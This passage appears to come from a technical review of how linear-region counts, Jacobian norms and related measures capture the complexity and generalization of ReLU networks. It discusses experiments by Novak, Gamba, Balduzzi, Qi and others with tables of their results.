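Rescaling a network's inputs or outputs changes the slope measures but not the region count. LeJeune and colleagues raise this as a problem for their own measure. A classifier chooses the class with the highest raw score, or logit. Multiplying all its logits by 0.01 leaves every decision unchanged but divides the Jacobian norm of the logits by 100 and their geometric complexity by 10,000. Scaling down the logits can therefore make a classifier look arbitrarily simple by either measure without changing its decisions.

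The scale of a network's output can matter to its behavior. In a regression task such as predicting house prices, the output has a real unit, so a network whose predictions barely vary is simpler in a meaningful sense. Scale can matter for classifiers too. LeJeune and colleagues argue that if training leaves only tiny differences between the logits, a little noise in a direction the training data never covered can change the decision.

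Forouzesh and colleagues suggest temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant so that the predicted probabilities match how often the classifier is right. This puts different networks on a more comparable scale. Another option is a ratio that lies between 0 and 1, such as slope spread divided by geometric complexity. For the three-unit network, this ratio is 2.24/4.8, or 0.47. Dividing the output weights by 1,000 makes the network almost constant but leaves the ratio at 0.47. Any measure that reflects this change has to depend on the scale of the output.

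Slopes also depend on the units of the inputs. A credit model's slope with respect to income is 1,000 times larger if income is in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, and income then dominates the Jacobian norm. The usual remedy is to standardize the inputs, as Novak and colleagues did by giving them zero mean and unit variance. Forouzesh and colleagues add that the problem doesn't arise when comparing networks on the same input data. It remains for networks trained on different datasets, because these measures have no natural common scale across datasets.

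### Rare, sharp changes

An average estimated from samples can miss a small area where the function changes sharply. The spike from the previous section, with height 1 and width 0.002 on the unit interval, has slopes of 1,000 and −1,000. Its true geometric complexity is 2,000. But a random sample of 100 inputs misses the spike 82 percent of the time, and the estimate is then zero.

With many inputs, even the exact average can be misleading. A spike of height 1 and radius r has second derivatives of about 1/r² in a volume proportional to r^d. The integral of their p-th power is therefore proportional to

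$$r^{\,d-2p}.$$

With ten inputs and p = 1, making the spike ten times narrower divides the integral by 10⁸. LeJeune and colleagues cite a result by Savarese and colleagues that relies on this effect: infinitely wide networks can fit any finite training set perfectly while being constant almost everywhere and having an arbitrarily small integral of second derivatives. Such a network only memorizes the training points, yet it scores as very smooth. A power p above d/2 prevents this, but the experiments on rugosity used p = 2, which is enough only for manifolds with fewer than four dimensions. LeJeune and colleagues doubt that real networks, which have finite width, learn such functions.

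The size of the weights needed to represent a function is a measure less likely to miss narrow spikes. Ongie and colleagues calculate that, for bumps of fixed height, it grows like 1/r as the radius r shrinks, in any number of dimensions. The Lipschitz constant also grows like 1/r, but it is difficult to compute. Along a line, measurements can avoid missing spikes by using the linear regions themselves. Gamba and colleagues follow the line from one region boundary to the next and find every region longer than a threshold of 10⁻⁶. They then calculate the absolute deviation piece by piece instead of from evenly spaced samples.

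Sharp changes matter most for adversarial examples, because an attacker looks for the worst direction, but Novak and colleagues state that their measure concerns average sensitivity. Daroczy (2020), in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks*, doubts that first or second derivatives with respect to the input fully capture adversarial robustness, because robustness varies across the input space. He proposes measuring how a change in the input alters the network's gradient with respect to its weights.

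### Logits or probabilities

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and the derivatives before and after this step can differ greatly. With two classes, let z be the difference between the two logits and p the probability of the first class. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dx}=p(1-p)\,\frac{dz}{dx}.$$

If the logit z has a slope of 10, the slope of the probability is 2.5 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.999. A confident classifier therefore looks insensitive whether it is right or wrong. Novak and colleagues, who measure the slopes of probabilities, found this effect in their networks. The points with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified points had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified points.

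The evidence is mixed on whether the Jacobian norm predicts test performance better when it is computed from the logits or from the probabilities. Novak and colleagues report that the logit version was less predictive in their fully connected networks. Forouzesh and colleagues found the opposite in four convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10, where the norm's correlation with test loss was 0.414 for logits and 0.116 for probabilities. For their own noise-based measure, the correlations were 0.648 and 0.381.

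The last two numbers deserve some caution. The formula that Forouzesh and colleagues print averages the output change over all classes before taking the variance. After the softmax, the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, so this average would be zero, and the experiments presumably used some other calculation. The two groups may disagree about the Jacobian norm because they were predicting different things. Novak and colleagues mainly looked at the gap between training and test accuracy, which doesn't depend on how confident the classifier is. Confidence, which depends on the size of the logits, affects the test loss because confident mistakes are heavily penalized.

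Whether to measure slope changes in the logits or in the probability depends on what kind of surrogate will replace the network. If z = 10x, the logits have no slope changes. The probability is an S-shaped curve whose slope rises from 0 to 2.5 and falls back to 0, for a total slope change of 5. A piecewise affine surrogate needs several pieces to follow that curve, while a logistic regression reproduces it exactly because it applies the same softmax step to an affine function.

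## Do neighboring regions compute nearly the same function?

According to Gamba and colleagues, several neighboring regions in a network with far more weights than it needs "could encode approximately the same affine function". A short derivation gives the exact change in slope between neighboring regions and shows when it is small. Measurements in trained networks cover only some distances and a few architectures.

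### The slope jump at one boundary

Let s_i(x) be the weighted sum that unit i receives, including its bias. The unit switches on where s_i(x) crosses zero. Take a point on that boundary where no other unit is changing state. Close to this point, the network's output is

$$f(x)=g(x)+v_i\,\max\big(0,\,s_i(x)\big).$$

Here g contains everything that doesn't pass through unit i, and v_i is the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's activation. Since all the other units keep their states, g and s_i are both affine and v_i is constant. The gradient is ∇g where the unit is off and ∇g + v_i∇s_i where it is on, so the slope jump is

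$$\nabla f_{\text{on}}-\nabla f_{\text{off}}=v_i\,\nabla s_i.$$

In the three-unit network from the first section, the second unit has the sum 2x − 2 and an output weight of −2. The formula gives a jump of −2 · 2 = −4, which matches the change in slope from 1 to −3 at x = 1.

With several outputs, v_i becomes a vector with one entry per output, and the Jacobian changes by v_i(∇s_i)ᵀ. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of ∇s_i, so it has rank one. The slopes change only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The two affine maps agree on the boundary because the function is continuous.

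The formula also limits how quickly the two maps diverge. If we keep using the old map after crossing the boundary, its error at a distance t from the boundary is the size of the slope jump times t. With a slope jump of 0.02, the error at a distance of 0.01 is 0.0002.

Hanin and Rolnick showed that most activation regions have different gradients, but by the formula, the difference can be as small as we like, because v_i and ∇s_i can both be tiny.

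### When the jump is small

In a wide network with random weights, no single unit has much influence. Suppose that every hidden layer has n units, that about half of them are on, and that each weight has mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. These are common starting values for ReLU networks. The squared length of ∇s_i is then about 2 in every layer, and v_i² is about 2/n. The squared jump is therefore about 4/n, while the squared length of the whole gradient is about 2. Relative to the gradient, a typical jump has size

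$$\sqrt{2/n}.$$

Crossing from one region into the next changes the gradient by about 4 percent in a network with layers of 1,024 units, 10 percent with layers of 200 and 45 percent with layers of ten, although the estimate is rough for layers that narrow. The formula behind the estimate doesn't include the number of layers, so the change is about the same in deep and shallow networks.

Narrow networks with carefully chosen weights can have much larger jumps in slope. In the ten-fold tent from the section on architectures, the slope switches between 1,024 and −1,024 at every bend between 0 and 1, which is the largest change possible between two pieces of equal steepness. At the bends made by the last tent, the unit that switches receives a signal with a slope of 512 or −512 and multiplies it by −4, so the size of the jump is 2,048.

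Training can also make some units more influential than others. Patel and Montúfar distinguish a kernel regime, in which the linear regions hardly change during training, from an active regime, in which they move a lot and training sometimes favors functions with few regions. If a strongly curved function has few regions, its slope must change a lot between some neighboring regions. The estimate for random weights is therefore a better guide to very wide networks in the kernel regime than to networks in the active regime.

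### How small jumps add up

The difference between the slopes of two distant regions is the sum of the jumps in slope along any path between them. If the path crosses K boundaries and each jump has size δ, jumps in the same direction add up to Kδ, while jumps that alternate in direction cancel almost completely. If the directions are random and independent, the sum typically has size √K·δ, because the products of different jumps average to zero and the squared length of the sum therefore averages Kδ².

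For example, suppose a function of one input has slope 1 at x = 0 and 100 evenly spaced breakpoints between 0 and 1 (at 0.005, 0.015 and so on), each with a slope jump of size 0.02. The last column shows how far the output at x = 1 is from the value the first affine map would give there.

| Jumps | Slope at x = 1 | Difference from the first map at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All +0.02 | 3 | 1.00 |
| +0.02 or −0.02 at random | 1, give or take 0.2 | 0, give or take 0.12 |
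| +0.02 and −0.02 in turn | 1 | 0.01 |

(The random row gives one standard deviation.) All three functions have 101 regions, and the slopes of neighboring regions always differ by 0.02. When the slope changes all have the same sign, the function nearly coincides with x + x² and takes four affine pieces to approximate within 0.01, whereas one piece is enough when the signs alternate.

Once a network has learned its task, the target function largely determines the sum of the jumps. In any network that closely fits x² between 0 and 1, like the 1,000-piece one described earlier, the jumps must add up to about 2. Gamba and colleagues infer from their experiments that neighboring regions become more similar in very wide networks, but greater similarity between neighbors would not by itself make distant regions more alike.

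The random case describes shallow networks before training. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) proves this for networks with one input and one hidden layer. The proof fixes the input weights at 1, so each unit switches on as the input moves right past its threshold. The slope at x is the sum of the output weights of the units that are on, so moving right adds one random weight at a time. With N units and output weights of variance 1/N, the slope has a standard deviation of √(K/N) after K units have switched on. As N grows, the slope behaves more and more like Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk.

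Balduzzi and colleagues also construct networks in which the jumps cancel exactly. Their "looks linear" initialization pairs each unit with a mirror image and gives the two opposite outgoing weights:

$$W\max(0,x)-W\max(0,-x)=Wx.$$

The two units in a pair switch at the same place, and their effects on the slope cancel there. Before training, the network therefore has many activation regions but computes a single linear function. The cancellation ends once training changes the paired units differently.

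### Depth and shattered gradients

In deep networks, the gradients at two inputs can be almost unrelated even if the gradient changes only slightly at each boundary between them. Balduzzi and colleagues explain this by counting paths. A path runs from the input to the output through one unit in each layer. If all its units are on, the path is active and contributes the product of its weights to the gradient. With random weights of mean zero, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so only paths that are active at both inputs make the two gradients similar.

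If half the units in each layer are on at each of two inputs and a quarter are on at both, each layer halves the share of active paths that the inputs have in common. The correlation between the gradients at the two inputs is then 1/2^L for L layers.

The same count works for inputs that are closer together. If a share p of the units in each layer are in different states at the two inputs, the correlation is (1 − p)^L:

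| Units in different states | 1 layer | 3 layers | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 10 percent | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.001 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

Adjacent regions differ in one unit, and their correlation is about 1 − 1/n at any depth, where n is the number of units per layer. For layers of 1,024 units, that is 0.999. Depth therefore has little effect on how similar immediate neighbors are, but the similarity fades over a much shorter distance in deeper networks.

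Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the effect with networks that have one input and 200 units per layer. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the plot of slopes looks like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looks like white noise, meaning that the slope at one input is almost no help in predicting the slope at the next. The slope may still change only slightly at each boundary, since many boundaries can lie between two inputs that are 0.016 apart.

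They also tested untrained convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on batches of 256 random CIFAR-10 images. The gradients at different images became less alike as depth increased, and did so much faster in networks without shortcuts between layers. A shortcut adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the switches. For a 100-layer network with shortcuts, the theory predicts a correlation between gradients of 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled down by a factor of ten, and 0.1 without that scaling. At the same depth without shortcuts, it predicts a correlation indistinguishable from zero.

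The assumption about which units are on holds on average in networks with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's inputs to have mean zero and variance one over a batch of examples. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without batch normalization, units deep in the network tended to be either on for every input or off for every input. Such units never switch, so p is small and the gradients stay more alike than the theorem implies.

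All these results concern networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training and describe its effect on training as an open problem. Their results are strong evidence against assuming that distant regions of a deep network are similar before training, but they don't show how similar those regions are afterward.

### Slopes close to a test image

The most direct measurement in trained networks comes from Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, with pixel values scaled between −1 and 1. One version was plain, one used batch normalization, and one used dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained each version at two learning rates, and all six networks classified between 97.5 and 98.3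 percent of the test images correctly.

Their comparison had four steps:

1. Choose 1,000 test images and 100 random directions from each.
2. Move up to a distance of 0.2 in each direction and record every region found.
3. In each region, compute the gradient of the difference between the two largest logits.
4. Compare it with the gradient at the test image, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

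Zhang and Wu report high similarity for all three training methods, though it was slightly lower with batch normalization. They plot the full distributions of the cosines but give no average. Small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 gave similar results, except that dropout also lowered the similarity somewhat. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that batch normalization makes gradients vary more across adjacent regions, but it doesn't mention that similarity fell only slightly and remained high.

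This comparison is more demanding than one between immediate neighbors, because it compares each region with the starting region, however many crossings separate them. But the distance is very short. A move of 0.2, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, changes each pixel by 0.007, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 shades of gray. One would also expect roughly this much similarity at that distance from width alone. For random weights and layers of this size, the path-counting rule gives a correlation of about 0.91 after 100 crossings.

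The choice of directions also limits the result. Zhang and Wu moved only parallel to the decision boundaries of the starting region, so the differences between that region's logits stayed constant. This excludes very few directions in 784 dimensions, but they include the ones an attacker would follow and the ones that lead most directly to another class. Zhang and Wu also found that regions at the decision boundary are usually narrower than those around test images, so the slopes may change faster there.

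Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the gradient. Slopes of 1 and 100 have a cosine of 1, while slopes of 0.001 and −0.001 have a cosine of −1. By this measure, the first two pieces of the nearly constant three-unit network are complete opposites, although their outputs hardly differ.

Inputs in the same region can also be classified differently, even though they share an affine map. Zhang and Wu searched each region that contained a test image for the point most strongly associated with each of the ten digits. In the plain network trained at the lower learning rate, an average region contained inputs classified as 8.8 different digits, which contradicts Hanin and Rolnick's conjecture that a network is unlikely to classify two points in the same region differently. At the higher rate, the average was 1.1. The regions are also much longer in some directions than in others. In the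 plain network trained at the lower rate, the farthest of the ten points was an average of 23.8 from the test image, more than 100 times the distance over which Zhang and Wu compared slopes.

### Affine maps across a whole dataset

Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, looked for similarity among the affine maps that a network applies to different images. They trained four networks on MNIST: a dense network with one hidden layer of 128 units, a small convolutional network, and two much larger image classifiers, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. Even in simple networks, fewer than 1 percent of the images shared an affine map with another image.

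They computed the local map at each training image and sorted the maps for each output into k groups with similar coefficients. For each test image, they replaced its own map with the average map of the nearest group and checked whether the classification was still correct. The table gives the number of correct answers on the 10,000 test images:

| Groups per output | Dense | Convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
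|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9,603 | 9,807 | 9,908 | 9,892 |
| 1 | 8,679 | 6,766 | 974 | 1,432 |
| 10 | 9,231 | 8,639 | 9,660 | 8,166 |
| 100 | 9,434 | 9,382 | 9,689 | 8,458 |
| 1,000 | 9,508 | 9,586 | 9,695 | 8,982 |
| 10,000 | 9,554 | 9,696 | 9,752 | 9,381 |

In the dense network, one average map per output still classifies 87 percent of the images correctly, close to the accuracy of the best linear classifier. The network's local maps are evidently variations on one affine function. In Inception-v3, a single average map does no better than guessing, but ten per output bring the accuracy back to 97 percent. Sattelberg and colleagues conclude that the number of linear regions is not necessarily a perfect predictor of a network's complexity.

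The ResNet-152 results support that conclusion less well. With 10,000 groups for 60,000 training images, each average combines only six maps, yet errors rise from 108 to 619, compared with a rise from 397 to 446 for the dense network. ResNet-152's maps for different images are therefore less interchangeable than the dense network's, even when their coefficients are similar enough to put them in the same group.

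The high scores don't establish that ten maps per output could replace the network. The procedure finds the nearest group from the test image's own affine map, which only the original network can supply, and the choice of group may already reveal which digit the image shows. Sattelberg and colleagues present the method only as a tool for analysis, and they warn that MNIST is a simple, nearly linear dataset that may skew the results.

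Sattelberg and colleagues also compared maps between networks by fitting a matrix that converts one network's local maps into another's. Maps converted from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 classified 98.4 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 99.1 percent for Inception-v3 itself. The least accurate conversion, from Inception-v3 to the dense network, classified 88.7 percent correctly. They note that some similarity is unsurprising because all four networks learned the same task, and that small differences in accuracy may correspond to meaningful differences in behavior.

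Architecture affects these comparisons, as it did in the work of Trimmel and colleagues, so a result for one kind of network may not hold for another.

### Longer paths and larger networks

For trained networks, the evidence of similar slopes is strongest within a distance of 0.2 from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, in networks with three or four hidden layers. Sattelberg and colleagues cover much larger distances and deeper networks, but they compare maps in groups and don't track how one map changes into another. Neither study reports the size of individual slope jumps or whether the jumps align along a path from one image to another.

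Existing tools could measure this. Sotoudeh and Thakur present an algorithm in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* that divides a line segment into the exact pieces on which a network is affine. It handles convolutional layers, batch normalization and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values) as well as ReLU. With the gradient g_k on each piece, one could calculate

$$R=\frac{\|g_K-g_0\|}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|g_k-g_{k-1}\|^2}}.$$

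This ratio is typically about 1 if the K jumps are random. For jumps of equal size, it is √K if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel. In the example with 100 jumps of 0.02, it is 10 for the function that curves like x + x² and 0 for the one whose jumps alternate.

Researchers have extended the extraction of local linear maps from simple ReLU networks to large language models with smooth activation functions and attention layers (Arcadia Science, 2025). Each map reproduces the model's output at one particular input. These models have no region boundaries, so instead of comparing neighboring regions, one would have to measure how quickly the map changes with distance from that input.

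## Does the region count follow task difficulty, model size and test error?

If neighboring regions often compute nearly the same function, the region count could rise while the network's behavior becomes simpler. Several groups have checked this by training networks of different sizes, or on tasks of different difficulty, and recording the count along with other measurements. Most also looked at generalization, which is how well a network handles examples outside its training data.

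### Thousands of fully connected networks

Novak and colleagues made the largest comparison. They trained more than 335,000 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small color photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The networks differed in width, depth, activation function, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and the scale of their starting weights.

Novak and colleagues limited their main comparison to networks that had learned their training data. They included 2,160 networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly and 2,097 that reached at least 99.9 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-100. They compared these networks by their generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

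For each network, they measured the average Jacobian norm of the class probabilities at test images. They also joined horizontally shifted copies of a test image into a closed path, sampled about a million points along it and counted transitions, the times a hidden unit switches on or off. Each transition takes the path into a new activation region, so the count approximates the number of regions along the path.

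Novak and colleagues found that networks with a larger Jacobian norm tended to have a larger generalization gap on all four image collections they used, which included MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The number of transitions had no general relation to the gap on either CIFAR collection. They show these results as scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so readers can judge the strength of the relation only by eye.

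They attribute the failure of the transition count to network size. The number of regions along a line is roughly proportional to the number of hidden units, so a network with 10,000 units will have about 100 times as many transitions as one with 100 units, almost regardless of what the two have learned. But larger networks often generalized better, and the best one had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network that could fit the data.

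The count did much better when size was the same. Novak and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that differed in a single setting:

- true labels or random labels
- training with or without shifted and mirrored copies of the images
- ReLU units or HardSigmoid units, whose output rises along a ramp and levels off at both ends
- training on small batches or on the whole training set at once

In all four comparisons, the first option gave a smaller generalization gap and a lower Jacobian norm, and in the first three it also gave fewer transitions. The HardSigmoid result follows partly from the definition, since a HardSigmoid unit has two breakpoints and a ReLU has one. The other two of those three comparisons are better evidence that the count carries some information about generalization within a fixed architecture.

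By both measurements, networks were also most stable near the training images. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and took both measurements along ellipses through three training images. The Jacobian norm and the density of transitions dropped close to the images but stayed level along random ellipses.

### Corrupted labels in two image classifiers

Gamba and colleagues tested region density in two convolutional networks. VGG8 is a plain network with eight layers and about 174,000 parameters, and ResNet18 has 18 layers, shortcuts between layers and about 700,000 parameters. To make the task harder, they corrupted between 20 and 100 percent of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained each network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. A network that memorizes arbitrary labels has to assign different labels to similar images, so one would expect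 its function to bend more.

They measured both networks along 1,024 closed paths. Each path starts at a training image and joins eight copies of it, shifted around a circle with a radius of 4 pixels. On every path they counted the regions and calculated the absolute deviation, the area between the network's output and a straight line, segment by segment. The table shows the share of paths on which each measure was higher after training on corrupted labels than after training on clean ones, averaged over three training runs:

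| Corrupted labels | VGG8, regions | VGG8, deviation | ResNet18, regions | ResNet18, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 40 percent | 0% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| 60 percent | 0% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 80 percent | 0% | 100% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 percent | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Absolute deviation rose on almost every path in both networks. The number of regions rose on most paths in ResNet18 but fell on almost every path in VGG8. Random measurement error would have produced both rises and falls, so the drop in VGG8 is systematic. The networks had fitted all their labels, so a failure to learn can't explain the drop either.

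Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, usually makes the learned function smoother. Without augmentation, absolute deviation was higher on at least 98 percent of paths. The number of regions was higher on 66 percent of paths in VGG8, but this percentage varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 40 points. In ResNet18, the number of regions was higher on only 3 percent of paths. So in ResNet18, corrupting the labels increased the number of regions and leaving out augmentation reduced it, although both changes made the output deviate more from a straight line.

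Training increased the number of regions on 79 to 100 percent of paths, depending on the setting, and increased the absolute deviation on every path.

Gamba and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between the two measures across the paths of a single network. It is 1 if paths with more regions always have more deviation, and 0 if there is no relation. It ranged from −0.15 in VGG8 with clean labels to 0.27 in ResNet18 with fully corrupted labels. Even at 0.27, one ranking accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in the other, so the number of regions on a path is a poor guide to how nonlinear the network is along it.

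Some of the contrast between clean and corrupted labels may come from the training procedure. In the standard runs with clean labels, Gamba and colleagues penalized large weights and stopped once the training loss fell below 0.19. With corrupted labels, they dropped the penalty and continued until the network fitted all the training data. Such training can produce larger logits, which increase the absolute deviation without changing any decision. This affects comparisons among the corrupted tasks less, but even there the deviation follows difficulty only roughly. It was highest at 80 and 100 percent corruption but didn't distinguish 40 from 60 percent in VGG8 or 60 from 80 percent in ResNet18.

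### Wider networks and double descent

As a network gets larger, its test error often falls, rises, and then falls again, which is called double descent. Researchers long expected only the first fall and the rise, because a very small network can't capture the pattern in the data and a large one can memorize errors in the training set. Test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit every training example.

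Gamba and colleagues repeated a double descent experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) to see which measure follows the second fall in test error. They trained ResNet18s of eight base widths on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent of the labels corrupted. The base width is the number of channels in the first stage, and the later stages are up to eight times as wide.

| Base width | Training error | Test error | Absolute deviation | Number of regions |
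|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Falls but stays high | Falls | Low | Rises |
| 4 to 16 | Falls to zero | Rises to a peak | Rises to a peak | Rises |
| 16 to 64 | Stays at zero | Falls again | Falls | Rises |

At a width of 16, the network has just enough capacity to fit the corrupted labels along with the true ones. Novak and colleagues conjecture that such a network would be especially sensitive because it has so little freedom in fitting the data that training pushes its weights to extreme values, while a larger network can fit the same data in many ways, including smoother ones.

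The experiment is the clearest case of the region count and the function's nonlinearity moving in opposite directions. Between widths 16 and 64, the function becomes closer to linear around the training images while the number of regions keeps rising. Gamba and colleagues conclude that the regions become more alike. That would explain the result, but slope jumps that cancel along the path would also reduce the function's deviation from linearity, even if the jumps didn't shrink.

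A defender of counting could also propose dividing the number of regions by the number of hidden units. A network of width 64 has about four times as many hidden units as one of width 16, so one would expect about four times as many regions even if both had learned equally smooth functions. If the actual increase was smaller, the number of regions per unit fell during the second descent, as the deviation did. This correction would test more fairly whether the count measures what a network has learned. But the theorems about depth and width bound the raw count, so a defender who adopted the correction would be conceding that the quantity in those theorems is not the right measure.

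### Predicting test error and measuring complexity

A measure of complexity doesn't have to predict test error. A network needs many steep pieces to fit a sawtooth correctly, while a network that outputs a constant is as simple as possible but usually wrong. Smoothness goes with low test error only among networks that have already learned the training set. Novak and colleagues compared only networks that fitted their training data, and in the double descent experiment the narrowest networks had low deviation but made many errors.

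The Jacobian norm correlates with test error partly because it measures the slopes of class probabilities, which are small wherever the classifier is confident. Novak and colleagues found on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that the slope of the correct class's probability depends closely on that probability. A network that fits its training data perfectly but is undecided about many test images will therefore have both a high Jacobian norm and a large generalization gap. Within one network, the norm reflects confidence more than the arrangement of affine pieces, though differences between networks can still reflect how steep their logits are.

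This problem doesn't affect absolute deviation, which Gamba and colleagues calculated from the logits. But they designed that measure as an alternative to region density, confirmed that it rises with corrupted labels and falls with data augmentation, and then faulted region density for not doing the same. The low rank correlations show that the two measures differ, but not which one measures complexity better.

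Test error provides an independent check on the region count. Across all their architectures and training settings, Gamba and colleagues found that networks with the same region density could have very different test errors, and that absolute deviation predicted the error better. Novak and colleagues had reached a similar result four years earlier with a different measure and different architectures. The evidence against the raw count therefore doesn't depend on accepting absolute deviation, though it is stronger evidence about generalization than about complexity.

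One could also reply that counts along short paths don't measure the total number of regions. VGG8 could have had more regions in total after training on corrupted labels, but fewer near the training images. Gamba and colleagues tried other paths through ResNet18, including shorter ones between images shifted by a single pixel and closed ones through random noise. On every path, absolute deviation separated the network trained on clean labels from the one trained with 20 percent corruption. Region density separated them poorly on the paths close to the training images.

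A global count might still do better, but nobody can currently check this for networks of this size because exact counting takes too much computation. The reply is also inconsistent with the claim that counting near the data is more informative.

### Random labels in a square

With two inputs, researchers can count every region in a bounded area instead of sampling paths. Qi and colleagues did this for a network with three hidden layers of 32 units. They scattered points at random over a square with sides of length 2, gave the points random labels and trained the network on between 200 and 10,000 of them. The table shows the average number of regions in the square over five runs, after different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data):

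| Training points | At the start | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs | 10,000 epochs | 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 1,784 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 2,730 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,288 | 2,233 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,360 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 97 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 44 | 68 | 41 |

As the task becomes more complex, the trained network uses fewer regions, which Qi and colleagues call "expressivity saturation." Memorizing 10,000 random labels is harder than memorizing 200, yet the network trained on 10,000 has about a sixtieth as many regions. This need not be a failure of the count, because the count is supposed to describe the function the network computes, and the network may have learned almost nothing from the 10,000 points.

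The evidence mostly favors this second explanation. With 10,000 points, the network formed no effective boundary between the classes, as expected if it can't fit individual points. Every small patch of the square contains a mixture of labels, so the network's best remaining option is to predict about the same probabilities everywhere, and a nearly constant function needs few regions. If there are two classes, the network has 2,274 weights and biases. Overall, training raised its region count with up to 2,000 points and lowered it with 5,000 or more, so the change came roughly when the labels began to outnumber the parameters.

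The upper rows also fit this explanation. Memorizing 500 labels should take more bends than memorizing 200, and the network had about 1,800 more regions with 500. When Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to memorize random points in a plane, the region count also rose with the amount memorized until training failed. If the same happened here, the lower count at 1,000 points would mean the network was already failing to memorize some of them. Qi and colleagues plot the training accuracy but don't list the values, so this part of the explanation is tentative.

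Even if the count describes the function correctly, it doesn't indicate how hard the task was. The same architecture had 1,725 regions after 100 epochs on 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, a standard easy exercise, and 1,925 after long training on 2,000 random labels. A moderate count can come from an easy task the network has learned or a hard one it has partly learned.

Two easily learned tasks also show how much the count depends on size. Qi and colleagues trained networks of three widths on the crescents and on a five-class problem for 100 epochs each:

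| Units in each of three layers | At the start | After the crescents | After the five-class problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 206 | 467 | 436 |
| 32 | about 1,152 | 1,725 | 2,505 |
| 64 | about 4,112 | 7,082 | 8,579 |

Training increased the count every time, and the five-class problem produced more regions in the two wider networks but slightly fewer in the narrowest. Width had a much larger effect. For the crescents, four times as many units gave 15 times as many regions, close to the factor of 16 expected if the count in a plane grows with the square of the number of units. The task was the same, so almost none of this increase reflects the task's difficulty.

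The results are harder to explain with three inputs. Qi and colleagues trained networks for 100 epochs on randomly labeled random points in a cube. A network with three layers of 16 units went from 868 regions to 1,281 when trained on 10,000 points, although it has roughly 640 parameters and can hardly have memorized that many random labels. With 100,000 points, its count fell to 608. The network with layers of 32 units started with 12,657 regions and ended with 12,209 after training on 10,000 points and 6,163 after training on 100,000. So a network can gain regions while learning little, and a task too large to memorize doesn't always make the region count collapse.

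The size of the collapse also depends on how the network is trained. With 5,000 points in the square and 10,000 epochs, 452 regions remained under the standard procedure, 579 with another common way of choosing the starting weights, and 962 with stochastic gradient descent as the optimizer. Qi and colleagues classify all three as collapsed, but 962 is only 16 percent below the starting count. With 10,000 points, adding a shortcut between layers didn't prevent the collapse.

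The five runs may also have started from nearly the same weights. Before training, the standard deviation of the region count in the square was never more than 3 across runs, which is surprisingly small for networks with different random weights. If the starting weights were that similar, the runs are weak evidence of how the result would vary with other starting weights.

Measuring slopes or absolute deviation on these networks would separate the two explanations better than counting regions does. If the 41 remaining regions compute nearly the same constant, the network is simple by any measure; otherwise, the low count leaves out some of what the network learned.

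### Networks that learn without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabeled images, often by giving similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same image. Contrastive methods also push the descriptions of different images apart. Self-distillation methods don't, so they use other techniques to keep the network from giving every image the same description.

Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted the regions of such networks in planes that pass through three images of different classes. They compared three training methods that use labels with four that don't:

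| Method | Type | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Labels | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | Labels | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | Labels | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | Contrastive | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
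| SimSiam | Self-distillation | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
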